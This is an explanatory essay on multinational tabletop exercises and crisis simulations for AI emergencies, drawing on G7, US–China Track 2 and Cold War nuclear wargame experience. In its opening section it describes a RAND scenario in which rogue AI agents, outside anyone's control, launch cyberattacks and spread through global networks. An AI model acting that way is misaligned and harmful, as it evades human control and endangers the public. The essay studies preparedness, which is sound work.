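# Multinational tabletop exercises and crisis simulations for AI emergencies

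## What crisis exercises are and why governments would play an AI emergency together

A crisis exercise is a rehearsal in which people take assigned roles, face an invented emergency and work out what they would do. Governments have long held them for wars, epidemics and cyberattacks. Since 2023, officials have also held them for AI emergencies, events in which the failure or misuse of an AI system threatens serious harm faster than ordinary procedures can handle.

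RAND, an American research organisation, ran one of these exercises four times in 2025. The players acted as the committee of senior officials that advises the US President on national security. They were told that a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, that similar attacks were under way worldwide, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in game time, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's networks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in all four runs thought cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital. But every role was American, so the exercise couldn't show how China would have responded. The central question about such exercises is what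 changes when other governments play too.

### Kinds of exercise, from talk to full rehearsal

In its manual for health ministries the World Health Organization, WHO (2017), separates exercises that people talk through from exercises that they carry out.

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator guides a discussion in which participants, in their assigned roles, say what they would do as a scenario unfolds. The G20 countries' health ministers held one at their Berlin meeting in May 2017, and the German Federal Ministry of Health based its *5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise Manual* on it so that others could run a version of the same scenario. Clade X and Event 201, pandemic exercises held in 2018 and 2019, used the same basic format. Tabletops take little of the players' time; RAND's lasted two hours and required no preparation. They are also the only type of exercise in WHO's scheme that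 does not need an existing response plan. Since there is seldom an AI plan to test, this probably helps to explain why organisers of AI exercises have mostly chosen tabletops.

In a wargame, opposing sides make decisions that change what happens next. WHO leaves this type out, which makes sense because a disease outbreak has no opposing side. Wargames tend to start like the US–China crisis in a Hoover Institution (2023) players' brief. The US Secretary of State meets Taiwan's foreign minister, a Chinese state newspaper calls the meeting hostile, and China's armed forces then hold large manoeuvres around the island. Wargames let researchers watch how people decide under pressure and how a crisis might escalate before a real one happens. For that reason, the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, has urged governments and funders to pay for more wargames on AI and nuclear danger.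 "Crisis simulation" means any role-played crisis, whether tabletop or wargame.

With a functional exercise the talking stops. Real offices use their real procedures and communication lines, under time pressure, against an event that somebody has made up. WHO gives emergency operations centres and the collection and transport of laboratory samples as things such an exercise can test. An AI version would have the duty officer of one government actually ring the duty officer of another, and would show whether anybody picked up. (A drill is smaller: staff repeat a single operation until they do it well.)

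Full-scale exercises move people and equipment into the field. They cost the most of any type of exercise and come closest to the stress of a real emergency. Armenia has run some that included preparedness for an avian influenza outbreak, according to WHO.

Live cyber exercises do not fit this ladder neatly. The largest, Locked Shields, combines the opposing sides of a wargame with the hands-on work of a functional exercise. NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has organised it since 2010. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports that the latest round has more than 4,000 people from 41 nations, in 16 teams, with about 8,000 attacks to fend off over two days. Each team plays a rapid reaction force helping Berylia, a fictitious ally. The team has to keep Berylia's power grid, 5G network and satellite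 systems running while also handling legal questions, the press and decisions at national level. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, a live opponent, or "Red Team", carries out the attacks.

Locked Shields involved 41 nations in 16 teams, so most nations presumably shared a team with at least one other and had to work closely with it. The teams play remotely from their own countries, though, and a defender could finish the two days with good contacts in one or two foreign agencies and none anywhere else. The participants are also allies and partners, which makes the exercise a poor guide to play between rivals.

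### Who does what in the room

The players are the people whose decisions the exercise is about. A management team runs the exercise around them. In WHO's scheme, an exercise director approves the purpose and objectives, facilitators keep the play moving, evaluators compare what happened with what the exercise was meant to test, and observers watch without an official role.

Facilitators steer an exercise mainly through injects, which are new pieces of information that force players to make a decision. An inject might be a phone call, a fake news bulletin or an intelligence report that contradicts the last one. Organisers usually write the injects beforehand in a timed script. They can also jump the scenario forward in time, as RAND did when it skipped a week.

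A wargame also needs an umpire, who decides what follows from the players' moves. RAND wrote its second turn in advance, so the rogue agents appeared whatever the players had recommended in the first. That works for learning what officials worry about and what they wish they had ready, but it shows very little about whether their chosen response would have worked. With an umpire, the consequences depend on what the players do, but they are only as good as the umpire's judgement, and nobody has much experience of AI emergencies to judge from.

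After an exercise, the players and organisers hold a quick debrief, called a hot wash, while memories are fresh. The organisers then write an after-action report (WHO prefers "exercise report"), which records what players decided, what went wrong and what should change. WHO also expects an action plan that gives the officer responsible and the deadline for each correction.

### Calm-weather habits and agreements made in a hurry

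Two diplomatic practices bear on whether governments should play together. The first is confidence-building measures, which are standing practices, such as regular talks, that lower the risk of states misreading each other. They became popular in the Cold War, and classic examples are direct lines between capitals, advance notice of troop movements, and rules for how rival navies behave when they meet at sea. *Military Confidence-Building Measures*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes their short-term purpose as correcting states' misperceptions of each other's motives. In the longer term, they are meant to stabilize relations and make larger agreements possible.

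Diplomats and researchers have been keen to apply the idea to AI, and UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, remarked on how often they invoke it. Participants at a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, drew up a list of measures for large general-purpose AI models. The list, published in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), includes both crisis hotlines and tabletop exercises. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues argue that such measures suit a fast-moving technology because they are often voluntary, can start small, and are easy to modify or drop. But a government can also drop a voluntary measure just when relations sour and the measure would be most useful.

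The other practice is the crisis agreement, an understanding that governments reach within hours, days or weeks of an emergency. Chatham House, the London think tank, advises governments to keep draft agreements ready "off the shelf", because leaders in a crisis have too little time to negotiate from scratch. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and French officials came to a similar view when they played through an AI-enabled cyber crisis. They needed international cooperation to deal with models that cross borders, but found negotiation too slow once the crisis had begun.

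An incident channel is an agreed line over which one government can warn or question another about an AI incident. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. An escalation threshold is a condition, fixed in advance, that moves an incident to a higher level of response. Without one, officials can spend the first hours of an incident arguing about whether it is a crisis.

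Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 means officials only, Track 2 means outside experts only, and Track 1.5 puts officials and outside experts together. Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, counts the less official tracks as confidence-building in their own right because they allow frank discussion below the level of formal politics. But a retired ambassador, who may speak more freely than a serving one, cannot commit a government to anything. The labels apply to talks between countries, so a national workshop does not become Track 1.5 merely because academics attend. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes one such workshop, held in Ottawa in March 2025, where Canada's Privy Council Office and a think tank brought together about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives to discuss what advanced AI means for national security.

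### Why an AI emergency would not stay in one country

People in most countries use the same few AI systems, so a fault or misuse that appears in one place will tend to appear elsewhere at about the same time. In a mild case of this, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexualised deepfakes. Major jurisdictions reacted within days, but each acted under its own law and timetable, and users in some countries could carry on as before. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, attributes this to missing infrastructure rather than a lack of will. It found no diplomatic channels for a rapid joint response outside a few established categories such as cybercrime.

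The companies that build the most capable systems are based in a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and China. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* points out that a small number of people in those companies make decisions that affect everybody else. This matters in an emergency because the engineers who could explain the model, or switch it off, may be subject to another state's laws. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, may be impossible to switch off. The officials in the European exercises faced such a model in their second turn and lost most of the leverage they had in the first.

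Governments may also struggle to tell who caused the emergency. Cyber incidents are already hard to attribute, and attackers can pose as somebody else. The European technology policy think tank interface counts both among the reasons states may escalate unintentionally. In an AI emergency, the system itself could also be responsible. RAND's players saw that their best response to a Chinese attack (mobilise, and deter China in the Taiwan Strait) was incompatible with their best response to a rogue AI (work with China at once to lock down networks). A government that mistakes a rogue AI for an attack by another country may spend the first week preparing to fight that country when it needs its help.

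Governments also can't wait until they are certain. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that escalation has to happen early enough for governments to contain the damage together. Meanwhile, each state is writing its own plans. China's national emergency response plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out. Foreign officials can read that list, but it is much harder for them to know what would lead Beijing to act on it or whom Beijing would call first.

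### What joint play is supposed to add

The main argument for joint exercises is that officials who play an AI emergency together come away with working contacts and shared expectations. Working contacts are named people in other governments whom they can reach in a crisis and who have the authority to act or pass the matter on. Shared expectations are accurate knowledge of how the others would interpret an event and respond to it. Both should help governments notify one another and hold routine talks in calm times, and agree quickly in a crisis.

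This is plausible but not obvious. Officials change posts, and a contact may be gone within a year or two. Players may hide how their government would really behave, especially from a rival, leaving the others with the same wrong expectations. Governments can also make contacts without a game. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Ordinary meetings could build that habit. An exercise is worth running only if it offers something that meetings do not, most likely the chance to watch the other side decide under pressure, with incomplete information, and to ask afterwards why it chose as it did.

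That chance depends on who is playing, and people often confuse quite different kinds of exercise. In a national exercise about an international crisis, officials from one country make the decisions. RAND's four runs were of this kind. So were the European sessions, although they involved three governments, because each country's officials met separately. Such exercises can show what American or Dutch officials would want from their allies or from China, but not what those governments would give, and the officials make no contacts abroad.

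A government can go a step further by inviting foreign guests to its exercise. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a four-hour tabletop on an AI security incident in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) counted more than 50 experts from the US government, companies and "international government offices". CISA planned to use lessons from this exercise and a second one in a playbook for handling AI security incidents, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Guests can meet their American counterparts and see how they work, but the hosts choose the scenario and purpose, and may learn little about how the guests' governments would make decisions.

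In a joint exercise, several governments play, and each has to take the others' decisions into account. The G20 ministers in Berlin did this for a health emergency. UNODA's catalogue of military measures similarly lists joint exercises under cooperation and invitations to observe manoeuvres under observation. A quick test of whether an exercise was joint is whether a foreign official's choice could have surprised the hosts and obliged them to respond. If not, it was a national exercise, with or without foreign guests, even if it was announced as joint.

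The G7 finance ministries may hold a joint AI exercise. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 16 October 2026 that the G7 intends to stage tabletop exercises on AI risks, though officials had set no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). The ministers were more guarded in their communiqué, which Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor quotes in *G7*. They wrote that they had discussed what frontier AI models mean for cyber risk in the financial sector and how to strengthen their "collective preparedness".

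## Choosing the purpose and the players

The G7 finance ministers have agreed to hold AI exercises, but their purpose isn't clear yet. An official at Japan's finance ministry told Reuters that the G7 would simulate AI-driven cyberattacks and use the results to check its routines and revise its crisis manuals, according to Colliander (2026) in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*. The *Financial Times* had instead reported that the G7 might hold tabletop exercises to assess how dangerous "frontier" AI agents are, meaning agents built on the most capable models. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor noted that the G7 communiqué only partly confirmed the *Financial Times* report.

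Revising a crisis manual and working out what an AI agent could do to a payment system would require two different exercises. The G7 needs the people who use the manual for the first and engineers for the second. The engineers may do better without a manual.

### Four purposes

Governments generally hold crisis exercises for one of four reasons: to teach leaders, to find problems that nobody has thought of, to test procedures, or to build ties with other governments. The choice largely settles how senior the players should be, how many can take part, what has to stay secret and how much publicity the exercise can stand. Some rules of thumb, all with exceptions:

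| Purpose | Who plays | How many | What stays secret | What to make public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching leaders | Ministers and heads of agencies | Few enough that each must decide something | Individual remarks | That it took place, and often the scenario |
| Finding unknown problems | Experienced officials below the top, and technical experts | Several small groups playing the same scenario | Who said what | The findings |
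| Testing procedures | The staff who would do the work | As many offices as the procedure involves | The weaknesses | That it took place |
| Building ties | Officials who would ring each other in a crisis | A small group that meets repeatedly | Nearly everything | Whatever the more nervous government will accept |

Leaders learn by having to decide. A minister who has ten minutes to choose whether to shut down an AI model that hospitals rely on will probably remember the choice longer than any briefing about it, but if 30 ministers took part, most would spend the session listening. Publicizing this kind of exercise does little harm and may do some good, because it shows allies and voters that the government takes the danger seriously. However, ministers won't come back if newspapers report that they failed to decide.

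An exercise meant to find unknown problems can be useful even if it goes badly. The best players are probably mid-level officials, who know how their ministry works in practice and can still admit when they don't know what to do. Repeating the scenario with different groups, as RAND did in four runs, also helps, because a concern that comes up every time is unlikely to be just one player's preoccupation.

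A procedure test has to include the staff who would carry out the procedure, down to the person who answers the phone at night. The test must also allow them to fail, which governments rarely want to do in public. In May 2026 the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the seven countries' financial sectors, tested improvements from its earlier simulations. Its announcement, *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026), describes the exercise as a success and lists no weaknesses. Leaving out weaknesses is sensible because a list would help attackers, but without one, outsiders can't tell whether the improvements worked.

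When the purpose is to build ties, the choice of players matters more than the scenario. The players should be people who would have to deal with one another in a real emergency, and preferably ones who aren't about to change jobs. They need time to talk after the game. They also need confidentiality, especially if their governments are on bad terms, because officials who expect to be quoted in print will stick to their government's position.

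### When one exercise tries to do everything

Suppose a government invites its ministers, its duty officers and a dozen foreign officials to a single afternoon exercise, and promises the press a statement at the end. In the first hour, an alert goes to an office that closed last year. A test of procedures is meant to find errors like this, but the duty officer doesn't want to explain it in front of the minister, and the minister doesn't want to explain it in front of the foreign officials. The facilitator moves on, the press office announces that everything went well, and a week later nobody has corrected the alert list.

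The purposes also call for different scenarios. Leaders need a plain story with a hard choice, while their staff need to know which legal power applies and who must sign off on it. An exercise meant to find unknown problems needs surprises. An organiser trying to win over a nervous foreign government may have to clear every inject with that government beforehand, which rules out surprises.

A large group also leaves each person little time to speak. If the 50 or more people at CISA's four-hour exercise had held a single discussion, each would have had less than five minutes on average.

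One exercise can both test a procedure and build ties between allies if the procedure is a way for them to contact each other, as in the G7's cyber exercises. Other combinations of purposes work better as a series of exercises than as one big event. Staff could first test the procedures in private, and organisers could then build a short exercise for leaders around the worst problem the staff found. The G7 Cyber Expert Group has adopted a long-term strategy of more frequent and regular simulations, which would leave room for this.

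### Playing with allies

The G7's financial authorities have years of practice with joint exercises. Their first cross-border exercise was planned for June 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *G7 Countries Will Simulate Major Cross-Border Cyber Attack on Financial Sector* (2019). Over three days, 24 authorities were to simulate an attack in which malware infects a technical component widely used in the financial sector. An exercise in April 2024 simulated a large-scale attack on financial institutions and market infrastructure in all seven countries. It involved 23 authorities, along with private companies, according to the US Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Conducts Cross-Border Coordination Exercise in the Financial Sector* (2024). The main aim was to improve communication and coordinate responses better.

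The May 2026 exercise again covered all seven countries. The group hasn't said that the attack involved AI, so it would be wrong to count this as an AI exercise. But the 2019 scenario could become one with little rewriting. If the infected component were an AI model that hundreds of banks use, the authorities would still begin by asking who was affected and whether to disconnect.

Players might have less time to respond in a real emergency. According to Colliander, the International Monetary Fund found that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, software suppliers had barely managed to close a vulnerability before attackers exploited it, up 20 percentage points in a year. A scenario with a leisurely first day may teach players the wrong habits.

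A bigger problem is that the players may not control the most important decision. The G7 exercises bring together finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities. These bodies can deal with banks and markets, but they generally can't make an AI company withdraw a model, and they don't decide how their country responds to a hostile state. The Japanese official said that private financial institutions might join the new AI exercises, depending on the scenario. It would be more useful to include the AI developers and the officials in each country who have power over them, because otherwise the players will have to guess what the developers would do.

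The G7 exercises are probably the best existing base for joint AI exercises, because governments take part together and do so repeatedly. Ministers have approved the AI plan after their deputies discussed it, which should make it easier for staff to spend time on it. The announcements are evidence that allies can rehearse coordination together, but they give no example of officials using a contact from an exercise in a real incident, and they don't show how much faster the G7 would agree in an emergency.

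### Bringing in the companies

Companies were central to CISA's 2024 exercise. The participants met at Microsoft's offices, and Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir also sent people. CISA did not make the scenario public, as is usual with tabletops. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency and companies work out whom to contact on the other side during an AI incident.

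This result is modest and believable, although Romans was speaking for the host within about a week of the event. Romans was also describing contacts between CISA and companies, so the exercise is evidence about how one government can get to know its industry. The foreign officials who attended may have made useful contacts too, but nothing in this account shows that they did.

Companies belong in most AI exercises because their engineers know the model best and can often switch it off. But an engineer may hesitate to admit, in front of regulators and competitors, that the company has no quick way to withdraw a model, and the company's lawyers will worry about who might eventually see the after-action report. Organisers can ease these worries by agreeing beforehand what they will write down and by leaving company names out of the record.

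AI companies have also been rehearsing on their own. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

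According to Curi, this planning is mostly about politics. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain strength in the midterm elections and move fast to shut AI down. They focused on educating members of Congress, hoping to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. A company may reasonably prepare for that, but it is poor preparation for the first night of an emergency, when a foreign regulator calls to ask whether the model is still running. Governments shouldn't assume that a company with an exercise programme has rehearsed that call. They could find out by inviting its engineers and incident staff to play, rather than its lobbyists.

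### Playing with a rival

American and Chinese experts with close ties to their governments have been discussing military AI in a Track 2 dialogue since about 2018. A former senior US official who took part described it anonymously in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. The official said that the Chinese participants preferred to start from broad principles, and that the group used case studies and simulated scenarios to show that principles alone would not help either military in a real incident.

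One role-play involves two countries with names like Green-Land and Blue-Land. The algorithm in one country's weapon malfunctions, and the weapon hits the other country's plane and kills the pilot. The country that owns the weapon then has to prove to the other that the strike was unintended.

The participants quickly saw that the weapon's owner couldn't convince the victim's government that the pilot's death was an accident. Between states as suspicious of each other as the United States and China, that government would assume that the attack was deliberate. The owner could make a convincing case only if it had done a great deal of work on safety standards and on being open about its technology before the pilot died.

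The former official called this a big eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who realised they would have to go into detail. Over the following years the group worked on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and then on how to test military AI. It also discussed who should investigate an accident. Neither government was likely to let the other lead an inquiry into its military, so the group tried to draft standards that would give each side some reason to trust the other's investigation.

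This story rests on the account of one anonymous American, who gave neither the date nor the hosts of the role-play, and DefenseScoop quotes no Chinese participant. The organisers also designed the game partly to make this point. In May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that others could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. Her warning lends the story some support because it shows that a Chinese expert shares the worry, but it doesn't show that she got it from a role-play.

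If the account is right, the role-play helped with the slow process of building confidence, because it changed what participants were willing to discuss. It also suggests that contacts can do only a limited amount in a crisis. A caller could use the planned US–China incident channel to say that a strike was an accident, but the call would achieve little if the recipient had no reason to believe it.

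#### Spying and authority

Anyone who proposes an exercise with a rival will hear that the rival will use it to spy. The former official assumed that somebody at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, but didn't mind, because the Americans wanted the Chinese government to hear their views, which would reach it faster through an intelligence report.

This is a good answer for outside experts with a message to pass on. I think it is weaker for serving officials, because an opponent who watches them play can learn how much provocation they will tolerate and how long they take to decide. The opponent could then stay just below the point at which they would react. Invented countries and retired players reduce this danger, but people also learn less about the real governments because the players behave less like them.

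Retired players can't commit anybody either, a limit that also applies to unofficial India–Pakistan simulations. The American participants tried to make up for this by briefing people who could. They met Pentagon officials before the May 2024 meeting in Thailand and planned to see them again afterwards. The former official also spoke of debriefing old colleagues over a beer, and hoped the Chinese participants did something similar. One participant credited Track 2 talks with helping get AI onto the agenda when Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. That may well be true, but it is a participant's own opinion.

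Briefings can pass an exercise's findings on to government, but not the relationships its participants formed. If a weapon killed a pilot in a real crisis, the American and Chinese officers on duty would still be strangers, however well the retired generals knew each other.

### Parallel play

Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Just before President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, she argued that a sweeping US–China framework on AI was unrealistic and that the two countries should pick narrow subjects where they clearly share a risk. Her suggestions included "joint or parallel scenario exercises", according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

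In parallel play, two countries each play the same scenario at home, then compare results. A small group from both countries would first write the scenario, with injects at fixed points and set questions after each one. Each government would then play it in private with serving officials, who could use their real procedures. Before seeing any results, each team would write down what it thought the other had done. The two sides would exchange summaries at the same time, so that neither could adjust its answers, and the small group would meet to discuss the differences.

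In the dead pilot example, the team whose weapon fired might investigate for 12 hours before calling, for fear of saying something untrue. The other team expects a call within the hour, so it takes the silence as a sign of guilt. Neither team has done anything foolish, but by comparing notes they would discover an 11-hour gap in their expectations. They could close it with a simple rule that whoever owns the weapon calls at once, even if there is nothing to report yet.

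Parallel play partly meets both objections, because the players have real authority and no foreigner watches them use it. But each government decides what to share, and may edit its answers first. The players also have to guess the other side's moves, so the exercise isn't truly joint. Only the people who write the scenario and compare the results get to know each other. Parallel play should therefore do more to build shared expectations than working contacts. It probably suits governments that are not ready to sit in the same room.

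Shamir and colleagues tried something similar among allies, running sessions country by country in Europe and comparing them afterward. Rival governments would have to do more of the work themselves, starting with writing the scenario. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote in the same month as Xiao that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Beijing would probably respond the same way if it were sent a finished American scenario for comment.

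The two governments might also do better to begin with an easier scenario than the one about the dead pilot, such as one where a criminal group attacks both countries and neither team has to play the culprit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the official talks agreed in May 2026 would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and Xiao and Cai both named cyberattacks as a shared risk.

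### Governments without a seat

A G7 exercise and a US–China exercise would both leave out most of the world. Chinese experts disagree about how much this matters. Cai argued that AI governance can't be a closed club of a few technological powers and must include the Global South. According to aisafetychina, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected think tank, held that only China and the United States have the capacity and resources to lead others towards an effective framework.

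The recent attacks on South Korean banks support Cai's position. They exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people, according to Colliander. The security firm CrowdStrike, cited by Curi, alleges that a hacker from China used AI tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, and asked Claude Code, an American coding agent, where to sell the stolen data. South Korea, where the victims were, would have no seat in an exercise limited to the G7 or to the United States and China.

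Even governments included in an exercise may be unable to participate fully if they lack access to frontier models. They can report damage and ask for help, but they have to rely on others to tell them what the model did. In May 2026 Japan's finance minister urged the G7 to ensure that like-minded countries have access to frontier models, so that they could deal with vulnerabilities together, according to Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026). G7 leaders have since discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, as reported in iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

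Even so, there are good reasons to keep an exercise small. With 40 governments present, delegates tend to read out statements, and hardly anyone will discuss a weakness. One compromise is to add a few players who fit the scenario, such as a country whose banks have been attacked if the exercise is about bank attacks. Organisers could also publish a version for anyone to play at home, as the German health ministry did after the G20 exercise in Berlin. Governments that played at home would make no contacts abroad. But if they sent back their answers, the organisers might learn that a country they had left out would have blocked the AI model nationwide before anyone contacted its government.

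## Playing a crisis with a rival: lessons from nuclear simulations

American officials have simulated nuclear crises since the 1950s, decades longer than anyone has simulated AI emergencies, but other Americans nearly always played the enemy. Real rivals have seldom played against each other. Most of the recorded games between rivals involved Indians and Pakistanis, mainly retired officers, former officials and scholars.

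### Schelling's games

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, ran crisis games for US officials in the late 1950s and 1960s. The format came from games that RAND's researchers had already been playing in the 1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) covers those earlier games.

Two teams, usually Blue for the United States and Red for the Soviet Union, sat in separate rooms. Each read a scenario that stopped when a decision was needed. The team argued, then sent written orders and messages to a control team, which acted as umpire and wrote the next part of the scenario. Neither team heard the other's reasoning until everyone met at the end.

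A veteran of the early 1960s games described them in an interview for WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster. The players were military and civilian people from the US government, with occasional guests from other NATO governments. The organisers tried to force the players into fairly aggressive action, which the veteran had expected to be easy but often wasn't. In Schelling's 1961 games about Berlin, the players kept finding ways to avoid a fight.

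Schelling's best-known argument for games was that nobody, however clever, can list the things that would never occur to him. A second player, being a different person, can think of some of them.

This matters most for signals. Suppose Blue moves an aircraft carrier away from the enemy coast to show that it wants calm. An analyst working alone knows what the move means because he invented it, but a team playing Red may conclude that Blue is getting the carrier out of range before attacking. The analyst could think about the problem for a month without seeing that possible misreading, which a Red team might reveal in ten minutes.

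But when an American plays Red, the adversary, any surprising moves still reflect how an American thinks. The game can show that a signal is ambiguous without showing how Moscow would interpret it.

### Proud Prophet

The most famous of the later games, Proud Prophet, took place in June 1983 at Fort McNair in Washington. Americans played the Soviet side, and the players included Caspar Weinberger, the US Secretary of Defense, who would have had to advise the President in a real war.

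*Nuclear War Games* (2024), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, summarises the journalist William Langewiesche's account of a simulated war between NATO and the Soviets. The Soviets begin with a chemical and biological attack in Germany. NATO replies with small nuclear weapons, on the theory that a limited strike can keep a war under control. The Soviets escalate slightly, NATO responds, and the players lose control of the war despite their good intentions. Paul Bracken, a political scientist who chronicled the game, later wrote that half a billion people died in its first exchanges.

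Bracken also argued that the game changed US policy by persuading leaders to give up ideas such as early nuclear use and to soften their language. This may be true, but the public evidence is weak. The Pentagon has released the after-action report only with heavy redactions. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, bases its discussion mainly on Bracken's book, Langewiesche's article and a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create and run the game. Bracken and Karber both worked on Proud Prophet, so they may overrate its importance.

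US leaders had other reasons to doubt nuclear war plans. President Reagan received his first full briefing on those plans in February 1982, more than a year before the game, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. The Archive, a research group that gets government documents declassified, calls Reagan one of the most nuclear-averse presidents of the Cold War. The game probably strengthened doubts that some leaders already had. To show that it did more, historians would need a document in which an official gives the game as a reason for dropping a plan.

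Even so, Proud Prophet exposed a weakness in the theory of limited strikes, which works only if the enemy recognises the strike as limited and chooses to stop. Planners could learn from an all-American game that their plan depended on this, but not whether the Soviets would respond that way.

### Why players held back

Proud Prophet was a single game, but *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) draws on declassified records of 26 American political-military games from the Cold War, in which senior officials faced the possibility of nuclear war. It examines whether the players were willing to use nuclear weapons and, according to the Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, how they explained their choices.

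Players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They feared retaliation, but they also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Their explanations matter because researchers could not have distinguished these motives by counting launches. A player who fears only retaliation might use nuclear weapons against a country that has none, while one who fears disgrace might still refuse.

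Pauly's result is compatible with Proud Prophet. Players may be slow to use the first nuclear weapon and still be unable to stop escalating once somebody has used one.

Players might be bolder in a game than in real life because nobody dies, or more careful because their colleagues are watching. History gives some reassurance. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, a review of Pauly's study, points out that the answer to whether US leaders would use nuclear weapons has historically been an almost unqualified no. But all this evidence is about Americans, so a planner who used it to predict restraint in Moscow or Beijing would be guessing.

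If Washington recorded and published its officials' reasons for restraint in AI exercises, Beijing could learn from them too, provided it believed them.

### Able Archer 83

Five months after Proud Prophet, NATO held Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise that may have frightened the Soviet Union. Headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, published by the National Security Archive, a limited nuclear strike by "Blue" failed to stop "Orange" forces. NATO commanders then proposed further nuclear use and carried out the simulated strikes on the morning of 11 November 1983. Because the exercise was meant to practise the procedures, this ending is poor evidence of what commanders would have decided in a real crisis.

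Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, handed over documents showing that Soviet officials saw the exercise as a prelude to an attack. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), the CIA's top officials dismissed the Soviet "war scare" as propaganda for more than a year. A memo by Leonard Perroots, then a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, later became important evidence of Soviet alarm. The Defense Intelligence Agency said it had lost the memo, but State Department historians found a copy in a CIA file.

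Miles (2020) makes the strongest case against the story in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, using archives from the former Warsaw Pact countries. Project RYaN, the Soviet bloc's intelligence programme for detecting preparations for a surprise attack, had supposedly set off the panic. Miles found that RYaN was nowhere near operational in November 1983, and that Warsaw Pact observers had watched Able Archer calmly.

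The argument continues partly because the documents have come out slowly. As late as 2017, a letter to the journal *Survival*, reprinted in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), corrected a historian's dates for the exercise. In November 2025 the National Security Archive (2025) republished records of the scare that, as the *Washington Post* had reported, the State Department had quietly removed from its official history.

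Miles's evidence makes it hard to believe that the whole Soviet bloc was bracing for war. It is less decisive about a few Soviet leaders or air force commanders, who may have been alarmed while most observers stayed calm. The claim that the exercise nearly caused a nuclear war remains unproven.

#### Tell the neighbours first

Even if this dispute remains unsettled, governments should tell their rivals beforehand about any exercise that could look like preparation for an attack. Giving notice has few drawbacks and could prevent a very harmful mistake.

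Such a rule already existed in 1983. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states gave notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. But Able Archer was a command-post exercise, which moves messages rather than armies, so it could worry Moscow without coming near that threshold. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of major strategic exercises. India and Pakistan signed an agreement on notifying exercises in 1991, a few years after a huge Indian exercise, Brasstacks, had led many in Pakistan to fear an invasion. Such agreements need to be maintained. *Reinvigorating South Asian Nuclear Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (Saalman and Topychkanov, 2021) describes the region's history with these measures as lengthy but fraught.

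An AI tabletop in a conference room is unlikely to alarm anybody, but a functional exercise might. If a government called in its cyber units at midnight, sent urgent messages to AI companies and disconnected several data centres, foreign intelligence services might notice. They could take this for the start of an attack, or for a real accident that the government was hiding. A threshold for AI exercises should therefore depend on what outsiders might see rather than on the number of participants.

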